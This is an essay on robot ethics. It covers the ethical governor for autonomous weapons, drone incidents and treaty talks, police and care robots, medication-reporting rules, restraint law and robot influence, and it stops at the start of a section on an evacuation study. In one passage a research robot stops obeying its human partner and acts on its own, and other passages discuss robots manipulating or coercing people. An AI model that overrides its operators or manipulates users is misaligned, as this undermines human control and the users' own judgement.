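The convoy example shows a flaw in the search for a proportionate attack. The program tries the most effective weapon first, finds the aiming point where it would do least harm, and stops if that harm is within the limit, so it never checks whether a smaller missile would have spared the taxi. The missile might have been a poor substitute, since the researchers rated it 20 per cent effective against a small convoy and the bomb 90 per cent. But the laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, even when the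 expected harm is within the limit.

A programmer could correct that, but misuse by the people who write the rules is harder to prevent. In Arkin's design, changing the prohibitions drawn from the laws of war requires two keys. Communications of the ACM also describes a companion program, the "responsibility advisor", that includes an override for stopping an attack. These measures would hinder a rogue officer, but not a government that wanted the prohibitions removed.

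### Recognising civilians and weighing their lives

The governor relies on the robot to identify correctly what it sees. In the funeral test, the simulation supplied the facts that the men were soldiers and the place was a cemetery. The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey objects that telling fighters from civilians takes common sense and an understanding of the situation, which may not be feasible for computers to calculate. A shepherd guarding his flock and a guerrilla may carry the same kind of rifle. Soldiers must also spare enemies who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a wounded man reaching for a bandage can look like one reaching for a grenade.

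A system for recognising fighters can seem accurate and still be dangerous where fighters are rare. Suppose it correctly flags 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of civilians. In a town with 20 fighters among 1,000 adults, it would flag 19 fighters and about 20 civilians, so roughly half the people it marked for attack would be civilians. On a battlefield with 900 fighters and 100 civilians, it would flag 855 fighters and 2 civilians. A robot's confidence that someone is a fighter is therefore misleading unless the calculation includes the likely proportion of fighters in the area.

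In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin described his own work as "baby-steps" and supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they met international standards. He saw no fundamental scientific barrier to building them, but wanted armies to use them only alongside soldiers, in narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states. He did not propose them for the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time.

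This reply answers much of Sharkey's objection, but it also weakens Arkin's case for using robots. His main evidence of misconduct by soldiers came from Iraq and Vietnam, where troops often could not tell fighters from civilians, and he would not yet use robots in those conditions. In a tank battle in an empty desert, there may be fewer civilians for a robot to save.

Machines also make mistakes in narrow situations. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery's system classified a British Tornado aircraft returning to Kuwait as an enemy missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. Better recognition or rules about when the battery may fire could prevent such errors.

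The legal rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Sharkey distinguishes the easy problem of choosing and aiming a weapon to limit the harm from the hard problem of deciding whether to use force at all. The governor addresses the easy problem. It can estimate that a bomb would kill two people in a taxi, but people tell it how important the convoy is and how many deaths that importance would justify.

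Arkin could defend this arrangement because commanders make the moral judgement in advance, but military advantage can change during a mission. If the convoy turns out to be retreating, or the war's last battle ended an hour before the strike, the figure entered before take-off is wrong. A faster computer does not help unless somebody updates the figure or lets the robot revise it, and a robot that revised it would be deciding what civilian lives are worth.

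### Objections that better machines would not answer

Asaro argues that people have a moral and legal duty not to delegate lethal authority to unsupervised machines, because the laws of war presuppose human judgement. On his view, applying those laws is more like trying a case than looking up a result, so even a robot that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would lack the judgement that the decision to kill requires.

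Arkin answers people who say that war is an inherently human endeavour by pointing out that atrocities are inherently human too. This doesn't quite meet Asaro's point, since judgement may still be needed even if people often judge badly. A better reply is that soldiers already use force without judging each victim, as gunners do when they shell a wood. Asaro's objection is therefore strongest against a weapon that searches a whole district for days and weakest against a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles for thirty seconds.

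Sparrow later objected that autonomous attacks may fail to respect the enemy. In *Robots and respect*, he describes two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics, then defends the intuition that such attacks would be wrong even if robots could distinguish their targets. He thinks soldiers may kill one another but must still relate to their enemies as persons. When a robot selects the target, perhaps nobody relates to the person killed in this way.

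The gunners are a problem for Sparrow too, since they know nothing about the people in the wood. He can reply that they at least decide to attack whoever is there, whereas an officer who releases a robot may not know whether it will attack anyone. This difference is real but one of degree, and it would disappear if the officer sent the robot against a particular column of tanks. Like others who appeal to dignity, Sparrow also has to explain why the difference should matter more to enemy soldiers than a better chance of being captured alive.

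Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend killer robots. They think the crucial question is whether robots distribute the risks of war fairly, not just how many lives they save. Suppose that ten soldiers and two villagers die each year when soldiers patrol a valley, and that three villagers and no soldiers would die if robots replaced the patrols. Total deaths would fall from twelve to three, but the villagers would be in more danger so that the soldiers could be safer. A better robot could remove this objection by killing fewer villagers than the patrols did.

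Better robots may also make governments more willing to go to war, because they would expect to lose fewer soldiers. Arkin acknowledged this worry. If robots cut civilian deaths by 30 per cent in each war but led to twice as many wars, total civilian deaths would rise by 40 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and they could not be found by testing the robots.

### Weapons that already select their targets

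Some defensive weapons have selected their own targets for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can search for, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, and Arkin also includes anti-tank mines in this group. These weapons attack objects, usually where few civilians are present.

Evidence about attacks on people is much weaker. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had hunted down retreating fighters with drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes the panel's description of "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone without an operator, and the manufacturer later denied that the Kargu-2 attacks without an operator's approval.

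The best-documented recent case is from Ukraine, where a small Russian drone hit a wall beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and exploded, killing three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. Ukrainian officers and drone specialists concluded that Russian operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where its software chose what to hit.

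According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, the drone's target was probably propane tanks. Investigators found no antennas for remote control, but this alone proves little, since the drone could have been following a programmed route. An unencrypted computer module provided stronger evidence. It contained images of the terrain and code that experts said was trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. In many earlier drones, an operator picked the target and the software only steered the last stretch. An analyst at an American research institute said the attack would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed.

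*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the drone as more autonomous than the evidence supports, because people had chosen the petrol station. The following day, *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) reported that, according to experts, nobody had confirmed that fully autonomous weapons had been used to target humans directly. The two reports can both be true, because the drone was apparently looking for tanks and killed people who were near them.

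Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. An autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one may look the same, and the module in the Russian drones is a commercial product that costs a few hundred dollars.

### What governments have and have not agreed

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes those laws, calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target humans directly. It would allow others, with limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. For example, a ship's gun that fires only at missiles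 could remain legal.

The two bans are based on different objections. Engineers might one day make an unpredictable weapon predictable, but greater accuracy wouldn't resolve the objection to anti-personnel weapons, which an ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Neither ban clearly covers a drone that reliably finds propane tanks in a city, so governments would also need the limits on targets and places to stop an attack like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

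Most governments say they want rules on autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, 164 states supported a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution tabled by Austria. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a later resolution, also non-binding, that called for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists five votes against it, from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

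A binding agreement could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members banned blinding laser weapons before armies had widely used them, and the ICRC cites this as a precedent. But the members decide by consensus, so one government can block the rest. After the previous review conference, in December 2021, the ICRC complained of "missed opportunities" (ICRC, 2021).

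The seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an "instrument". According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts may recommend a binding protocol, but the conference did not commit to one.

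ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) identifies Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries supported regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which is fighting a war with heavy drone use, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. In 2018, China favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody can stop once they start, so the ban would cover few real weapons.

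Arkin doubted that a ban on autonomous weapons would work, noting that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139 without success. The ban on blinding lasers is a more encouraging precedent, but inspectors can recognise those lasers by their hardware. If an army can make a drone autonomous by changing its software, inspectors would have to rely on mission records and wreckage. That is a reason to require armies to keep such records. Rules would still be useful, since governments also have to instruct their own troops and manufacturers.

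### Police robots and crowd control

None of this would settle Arkin's other example, because the convention on conventional weapons expressly excludes riots and similar disturbances, and police work under stricter rules than armies. Soldiers may ordinarily attack people for being enemy combatants, even when they are asleep, but police may use force only in response to what a person is doing. The United Nations' principles of 1990 allow police to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers should normally identify themselves, give a clear warning and allow people time to obey it.

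In the best-known killing by a police robot, the police delegated no decisions to the machine. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out for hours in a college building. Police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and detonated the charge. An officer controlled the robot throughout, so the moral question was the same as if police had shot him with a rifle, namely whether they had to kill him.

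In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with remotely controlled robots in extreme circumstances. After protests, it reversed the decision a week later. The same year, the company Axon announced a drone armed with a Taser to stop school shootings, then paused the project when nine members of its ethics board resigned. Many people evidently objected to armed police robots even though a human would have decided whether to use force in both cases, perhaps because they expected officers to use force more readily from a distance.

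Police now use robots mostly for surveillance and carrying things. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that more than sixty bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot. Before the 2026 World Cup, the Mexican city of Guadalupe bought robot dogs to send officers live video from dangerous places. Chinese police have tested a ball-shaped patrol robot that can carry net guns and tear gas. In December 2025, Hangzhou stationed a robot at a road junction to direct traffic and warn cyclists who crossed the stop line. There is no good public evidence that any of these machines decides for itself when to use force against someone.

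If a city let a robot decide when to use tear gas on a crowd, the robot's ethical governor would need very different rules from Arkin's, because a protester can end any justification for force by putting down a stone, while a convoy remains a target as it drives along. The robot would have to recognise that change, and also that a woman has not obeyed an order to leave because she is deaf, or that a man is standing still because the crowd behind him has blocked the street. Better sensors might solve some of these problems.

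A robot would not have the standing to break up a protest. An order to disperse changes what people may lawfully do, and whether it is justified depends on how much disorder a city should tolerate for the sake of free assembly. Protesters can ask a police commander for her reasons, argue with her, and sometimes persuade her to wait ten minutes. A robot could broadcast her order in six languages and still leave the decision, and any discussion of it, to her. If the robot decided when to disperse the crowd, there might be nobody on the street who could explain or change the decision.

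Arkin's point about self-preservation is stronger in policing than in war. Police officers often justify shooting someone by saying they feared for their own lives. If a robot goes in instead, the officers outside are in less danger and can wait, unless the person inside is threatening somebody else. This is a good reason to send a robot in first, but not to give it a gun.

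## Robots that care for dependent people

A care robot may block a man's way to protect him from his own choice, whereas a police robot usually does so to protect other people. He may also be unable to agree to this in advance or object to it afterwards. A woman with advanced dementia may not understand what the robot is, so putting up with it does not mean she has consented. Normally somebody else has delegated the authority, such as a daughter who bought the robot or a manager who leased twenty, and that person may also benefit, by getting more sleep or paying less in wages.

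Dependence also varies from one decision to the next. A man who can no longer manage his bank account may still know whether he wants a bath.

### How a robot decides whether to report a refused tablet

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who would keep machines out of decisions on which ethicists disagree, tested their ideas on a robot that reminds patients to take medicine. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how they programmed Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to find a patient, bring him his medicine and talk to him. If he refuses the medicine, the robot cannot force him to take it, but it can accept his decision, remind him again later or email an overseer, typically a doctor.

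The robot has to balance the duties to benefit the patient, prevent harm to him and respect his autonomy. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, which means each holds unless another outweighs it in a particular case. W. D. Ross, who set out this approach in 1930, relied on intuition to settle conflicts between duties, but a computer needs a rule for settling them.

Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, explain how they found one for a similar dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and his doctor must either accept this or try again to change his mind. Anderson and Anderson scored each option on each duty from −2 to +2, much as in the lane-drifting example. In one case, a man refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands that he risks complications, which are unlikely to be severe.

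| Option | Respect for autonomy | Preventing harm | Benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept his refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Try again to persuade him | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The last column, which is not part of their method, shows that the doctor would keep pressing him if she simply added up the scores. According to Anderson and Anderson, however, medical ethicists would accept his refusal. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) reports a proof that giving each duty a fixed weight cannot capture how the duties interact either.

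Their scoring allowed 18 cases of this dilemma. They gave a learning program the correct answers for four, and it produced a rule that was also correct for the other 14. Under this rule, the doctor should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The religious man's refusal is fully autonomous, so the doctor should accept it.

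The "correct" answers came from a 1989 discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, which Anderson and Anderson believed reflected a consensus among bioethicists. The result is therefore good evidence that those judgements follow a simple pattern, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

For the reminder robot, the program GenEth learned a separate rule about when to notify the overseer. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, state it in terms of differences. Let Δ be the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying. The robot should notify if at least one of these lines is true:

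- Δharm prevention ≥ 1;
- Δbenefit ≥ 3;
- Δharm prevention ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.

In their example, a patient refuses a medicine that he needs in order to avoid some harm. Notifying scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, and not notifying scores −1 and +1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives 1 − (−1) = 2 for preventing harm and −1 − 1 = −2 for autonomy. The first line is true, so the robot sends the email.

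Suppose he had refused a vitamin instead. Missing it does no harm, and the benefit scores are −1 for not notifying and +1 for notifying. The differences are 0 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. None of the three lines is true, so the robot accepts the refusal without notifying anyone.

Under this rule, the robot would report the religious man's refusal of the antibiotic, because reporting it scores two points better on harm than accepting it, although the earlier rule had the doctor accept his decision. Anderson and Anderson treated notifying a supervisor as the robot's equivalent of trying again, but the robot's rule has no exception for a fully autonomous refusal. They could reply that an email doesn't force him to take the antibiotic, and that the doctor who reads it can apply the earlier rule and accept his refusal. But the robot would still be telling her, perhaps twice a day,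 something he may have wanted to keep private.

Other designs would treat him differently. *Machine Ethics in Care* asks whether building a care robot to act on its user's values, as a "moral avatar", would increase the user's autonomy. Such a robot would presumably respect the refusal. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, to secure a good enough level of expected welfare. His beliefs would then seem to matter only to the extent that ignoring them made his life worse.

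### What the doctor and the ethicists still decide

Before the robot starts work, the overseeing doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it and how many hours that harm would take to develop. She also enters the greatest expected benefit and how long it would take to lose it. Anderson and Anderson explain that the robot uses these figures to raise or lower the scores as time passes. If harm builds up steadily and the doctor enters four hours instead of eight, the robot will reach the threshold for sending an email in half the time. Her estimate largely determines how long a patient can refuse the dose undisturbed, although the patient enters none of the figures.

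Ethicists have to supply the cases and sometimes the duties. If they give opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, GenEth detects the contradiction, but the ethicists have to resolve it by correcting an answer, using a finer scale or naming a difference that the scores missed. For example, two women might refuse the same heart tablet at the same hour, and the ethicists would report only one of them because the other has decided that she has had enough treatment.

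The robot also treats the patient as a competent adult, though in a care home the patient's competence is often in doubt. The doctor's rule depends on whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and nothing the overseer enters would give the robot that information.

Letting the doctor decide does not always solve the problem. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Anderson and Anderson discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. They think the robot should refuse and contact his doctor if she has told it to report heavy drinking, which could be a sign of depression or interact dangerously with his medicines. That is reasonable if he agreed to the arrangement while sober. Without his agreement, it is hard to see where the doctor's authority comes from. Her right to advise a competent man about his drinking does not include rationing his wine at home,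 so she can't delegate the rationing to a robot.

Human review also has to come soon enough to prevent harm. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a similar dilemma in which a care worker based elsewhere reviews the robot's records several times a week. If a man stopped taking his vitamins on Monday, a review on Thursday is early enough, but it could be far too late if he stopped taking insulin.

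### A resident who wants to leave at two in the morning

The reminder robot's most intrusive act is to send an email, but a robot at a front door could do much more. For example, an 82-year-old woman with dementia might come to the front door of her care home in her nightdress at two o'clock on a January morning and say she has to collect her children from school. A robot in the hall could inform her, persuade her, call staff or block the door.

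Stopping her for her own good would be paternalism, interfering with someone's choices without their consent in order to benefit or protect them. Philosophers distinguish a soft form, which interferes only when a choice is not really voluntary or informed, from a hard form, which overrides even a clear-headed choice. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a passer-by may pull back a man about to step on to an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Mill thought that once the man knows about the danger, he should normally be free to take the risk.

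**Informing** her interferes least. The robot can tell her that it is two o'clock and freezing outside, and her answer may help staff judge how much she understands. But it would be cruel for the robot to explain that her children are in their fifties and her husband is dead, because she may hear of his death as if for the first time, and again the following night.

**Persuading** her can mean inviting her to have a cup of tea first, which she is free to decline. It can also mean telling her that the school has closed for the day, which would probably work better but is a lie. Carers disagree about whether such lies are kind, so a manager should let a robot tell them only after deciding this openly, preferably with the family.

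**Calling staff** takes away some of the woman's privacy but brings someone who can talk to her, fetch her coat and perhaps walk round the garden with her. It is usually the best response if someone is free to come. At night, though, the only carer for thirty people may be ten minutes away, helping someone who has fallen. The hard question is what the robot should do until the carer arrives.

**Blocking the door** is a use of power, even if the robot does it politely. On Anderson and Anderson's scale for the doctor, forcing a patient to do what he does not want scores −2 for autonomy. Mill's bridge example gives some support for a short delay, since the woman doesn't want to freeze and doesn't realise that she might. It gives much less support for keeping her in every night, and none for keeping in the man from the next room, who has mild dementia and wants to smoke outside in his overcoat.

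The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, draws similar distinctions. Carers must presume that an adult can make her own decisions, and an unwise decision does not prove that she can't. She has capacity for a particular decision at a particular time if she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. The Act generally protects a carer from liability for giving ordinary care if he has taken reasonable steps to establish whether she has capacity, and reasonably believes that she lacks it and that his action is in her best interests.

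To restrain her, the carer must also reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Under the Act, restricting a person's movement is restraint whether or not she resists, so a robot that parks in front of the door may be restraining her. Keeping her in the home under constant supervision can deprive her of her liberty, which ordinarily requires the home to have separate authorisation.

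These conditions fit some robots quite well. The night carer might look through the robot's camera, speak to the woman and tell the robot to hold the door until he gets downstairs. He then holds the belief that the Act requires, and the robot carries out his decision. The people who assessed her might also have drawn up an authorised plan under which she doesn't go out alone at night. The robot then acts as a lock, though someone still has to come when she is distressed.

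Suppose instead that the manager tells the robot to stop any resident who seems confused. On Wednesday it stops the smoker. The manager was asleep and formed no belief about whether he could decide to go outside that night. The robot's software may have calculated a probability that he was confused, but on a natural reading the Act requires a reasonable belief held by a person. The manager has tried to delegate a judgement that she was supposed to make herself or leave to another person. A court might be more lenient with her if the software had an excellent record.

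Better software would not remove every limit on what a care robot may do. No carer may lock in a resident who has the capacity to decide to leave, use more force than the danger requires, or confine people to make the night shift easier, so no carer can give a robot the authority to do these things. A daughter who pays for the robot doesn't gain that authority either. Even if she has a power of attorney over her mother's welfare, she can authorise restraint only under conditions similar to those that apply to carers.

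Robots that use their bodies to restrain people could also injure them. A frail woman who pushes against a heavy machine may fall and break her hip. A door that opens after a two-minute delay, while an alarm rings upstairs, would be safer than a robot that holds her by the wrist. It would also let her out in a fire if staff had linked it to the fire alarm.

### Whether robots would leave people with less company

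A robot that never restrained anyone could still make residents' lives worse. Robert Sparrow, the critic of autonomous weapons, and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that robots should not replace human carers for older people. Their reasoning was roughly this:

1. People in care need company, respect and affection as well as food and clean sheets.
2. Robots cannot provide these, because they do not care about anyone.
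3. Care homes under pressure to save money will use robots to employ fewer people.
4. Residents will therefore get less of what many of them lack most.

The argument extends even to robots that clean floors, since a human cleaner may be the only person who stops to chat. Sparrow and Sparrow also imagined a care home run entirely by machines, where the residents are healthy and believe that the robots love them, and found the prospect horrifying. Someone who thinks only the quality of people's experiences matters will be less troubled, but many people want actual affection and not just the feeling of it.

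Sharkey (2008) drew on their work in *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* when he warned that robots could leave older people cared for only by machines. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey weighed the possible gains against the losses. The table groups their main points by what the robot does.

| What the robot does | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with eating, washing or moving | Less dependence on other people | Feeling handled like an object, with little control |
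| Watches over health and safety | More years at home | Privacy, and liberty if the robot starts preventing risky actions |
| Keeps people company | Entertainment, and something to talk about with others | Deception, and being treated like a child |

They thought that any of these robots could reduce human contact. They also asked how much control older people should have over the robots, since a resident might order one to do something dangerous. But they concluded that, with foresight and careful guidelines, care robots could make people less dependent and even give them more opportunities to meet others.

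Prescott, Epton and colleagues, in *Robot Companions For Citizens*, argue more strongly for the benefits. They expected the number of people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age in Europe to rise from 28 in 2010 to 58 in 2060. They also pointed to carers' low wages and serious concerns about poor care. Robots could do some of the lifting and leave carers more time for people.

This reply casts doubt on the Sparrows' comparison, because a resident without a robot may wait forty minutes for a stranger to take her to the toilet, rather than get a friendly carer with time to talk. Prescott and colleagues suggest that people might prefer machine-like robots for intimate tasks because they would be less embarrassed. A woman who can wash with a robot's help also decides for herself when to wash. An hour without human carers can matter a lot to someone who depends on them all day.

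It does not answer the third step of the Sparrows' argument, though, because a care home does not have to use the time it saves to talk with residents. Prescott and colleagues were also seeking European research funding for such robots, which gave them a reason to be hopeful. A local authority that pays for care could test their prediction by recording how many minutes a day staff spend with each resident before and after the robots arrive, and could make that time a condition of the contract.

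Children are a different case because parents may properly restrain them. A father may shut a gate to keep a toddler off the stairs, and he may let a robot shut it for him. By 2008, Japanese and South Korean companies had developed child-minding robots that could play games, recognise faces and sound an alert when a child wearing a radio tag wandered out of range. Sharkey argued that year that, because such a robot keeps a child physically safe, parents might leave children without human contact for many hours a day, or possibly for days.

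Sharkey admitted that nobody knew what this would do to a child, since researchers cannot ethically run the experiment. His closest evidence came from studies of infant monkeys, which developed severe social problems when raised with only inanimate substitutes for their mothers. Those monkeys had no other attachments, whereas most children with a robot minder would still be with their parents in the evening. The studies are therefore weak evidence about an hour with a robot after school, but more relevant to the extreme case he had in mind. He also found no laws or guidelines on robot minders except those on negligence, which no court had applied to such robots.

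The market has developed more slowly than he feared. One of his examples, Mitsubishi's Wakamaru, carried messages for older people and reminded them about their medicine. According to Prescott and colleagues, it cost $14,500, could do little and sold so badly that production ended after three months.

### What recent trials let the robots do

Most robots researchers have tested in care are companions. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* reviewed 34 randomised trials published between 2015 and 2024. Eleven used PARO, a robot seal that responds to touch; sixteen used humanoids such as Nao and Pepper; and seven used other companions and robot pets. Fourteen of the trials involved older people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment, and nine involved autistic children and adolescents.

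Lim and Oh (2025), in *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, studied 66 people with mild to moderate dementia at two day centres in Daegu, South Korea. Half attended twelve 50-minute sessions with a social robot over six weeks, and the other half received their usual care. The robot group's average cognitive score rose from 18.1 to 21.9, while the other group's stayed at about 18.2. Based on the spread of results that Lim and Oh report, the 3.8-point difference has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 5.7 if the participants' results were independent.

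That is a large improvement for six weeks. But the robot group also received ten hours of organised activity that the others did not, so the trial cannot separate the robot's effect from that of the activity. A comparison group that spent the same ten hours playing cards with staff would have helped, and would have been closer to the choice that the Sparrows worried about.

In *An RCT assessing the effects of varying exposure times* (2025), Inoue, Kono and colleagues randomly assigned whole group homes for people with dementia in Japan to use PARO, a robotic seal, for an hour either once or three times a week. They measured residents' behavioural and psychological symptoms and the burden on professional carers. This design can show whether more time with PARO is better than less, but not whether either amount is better than none, because every home had one.

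*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested the seal with as little help from carers as possible. This is a fairer test of the robot itself, because an enthusiastic carer can make almost any activity enjoyable. Using the robot this way is also most likely to tempt a manager to cut staff. Takanori Shibata, who invented PARO, co-authored both Japanese studies.

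*Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) analyses documents written by and for the developers of ElliQ, a companion robot for people who live alone. Such documents can show how a company thought about ethical problems, but not whether its customers were better off. The chief executive of ElliQ's maker co-wrote the paper.

The robots in the Korean and Japanese trials made almost no decisions about the participants. Researchers set the number and length of sessions, and in the 2025 Japanese trial the robot seal sat on a table in a communal area. A good result would support using the seal in this way, but not letting a robot decide who may go out.

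A trial's findings also depend on which outcomes it measures. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed randomised trials for effects on quality of life and on symptoms, including agitation and anxiety. A resident who stops asking to go home will probably score as less agitated, whether she has become content or has given up. To test a robot with some authority, researchers would also have to count how often it reported a refusal that the doctor then accepted, how often it delayed someone who was entitled to leave, and how long those people waited for a human to come.

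## How robots influence people without any authority

The robot seal in the Japanese care trials made no decisions for anyone, but researchers introduced it because they expected it to change how residents felt and behaved. Habershon and Woods's 2006 question about robots' influence also covered effects of this kind. Limits on such effects have to depend on how the influence works, especially whether it works through a person's judgement or bypasses it.

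### Five ways to influence a man who likes cake

Suppose a man with diabetes lives with a home robot that fetches his food, and its makers want him to eat less sugar.

| Kind of influence | What the robot does | What happens to his judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Tells him how much sugar is in a slice and what his doctor advised | He gets reasons that he can check and reject |
| Nudging | Serves fruit unless he asks for cake | He can still have cake, but the default works mainly through habit and inattention |
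| Manipulation | Hangs its head and says it will be sad if he eats the cake | He responds to a feeling the robot doesn't have |
| Coercion | Threatens to tell his daughter | He weighs his options as usual, but the threat has made one of them worse |
| Dependence | Plans all his meals for years | He gets out of practice at deciding what to eat |

Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, and so do many nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word "nudge" in 2008, defined it as a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters what people do, without forbidding any option or greatly changing their financial incentives. Serving fruit by default fits this definition. A robot that asks "Are you sure?" before it fetches a third slice is also nudging, but its question makes the person think.

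Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. On one common view, a manipulator influences people through a false belief, or through a feeling that has little to do with the merits of the choice. By that standard a nudge can be manipulative too, for instance if the robot hides the cake behind the fruit and says there is no cake left.

A threat works only because the person can reason about it, so coercion wrongs him in a different way, by attaching a penalty to something he was free to do. If the robot locked the cake away instead, it would be using power, like the door that locks itself.

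Depending on a robot can do harm even if all its advice is good. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that people in a burning building might wait for a robot to appear before they start to leave, losing valuable time even though no robot told them to wait.

### Whether a body and autonomy make robots special

A talking speaker on the kitchen shelf could do several of these things. Scheutz and Crowell, in *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, argued that people nevertheless treat robots differently from other machines. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

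1. People evolved to work out what others intend from cues such as movement, gaze and posture, and they do so quickly and largely automatically.
2. A machine that has a body and chooses its own actions provides such cues. A desktop computer lacks the body, and an ordinary car lacks the autonomy.
3. People will therefore tend to treat autonomous robots more like human beings than like machines.
4. Designers can use this tendency to make robots easier to work with, or to exploit people.

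Scheutz and Crowell supported this with two experiments in which a person and a robot explored an imaginary planet. Only the robot could transmit their findings, and it had to reach a place with a good signal within three minutes. In the first experiment, one version of the robot always obeyed. The other stopped obeying after two minutes if the team had not found a signal, and went to look for one itself. Five people worked with both versions, and some rated the independent robot higher while others didn't.

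The second experiment, with 35 people, varied the robot's voice and its distance from the person. In some sessions the robot sounded increasingly stressed as it announced that its battery was low. After hearing the stressed voice, people agreed more strongly that robots should have their own goals and be somewhat autonomous. The change was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but this was one of five questions, and a standard correction for that would raise p to 0.05.

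Scheutz and Crowell called their evidence "indirect". Neither experiment could show that a body and autonomy together produce the effect, because the robot had a body in both and only the first varied its autonomy. A proper test would compare all four combinations of having or lacking a body and having or lacking autonomy.

They also suggested testing whether people work differently when a robot is present, as they do in front of another person. The World Economic Forum's *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* (2018) describes a study of this kind with 58 young adults. They had to name the colour a word was printed in, which could differ from the colour the word named. People did better under a "mean" robot than under a "nice" one. Both robots were physically present, so the robot's manner evidently mattered too.

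Some evidence suggests that a robot's body matters. In 2011 Bainbridge and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow a robot's odd request to throw a book into a bin when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on video. But Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, combined studies of physical and virtual robots and concluded that interactive function was as important as physical form. Step 4 doesn't depend on the claim about bodies. If a stressed voice makes people more sympathetic to a machine, companies can exploit that whether or not the machine has a body.

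### Following a robot into the smoke

The best-known experiment on robots' influence, run in a building at Georgia Tech, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it make mistakes. Robinette, Li, Allen, Howard and Wagner published it in 2016 as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*.

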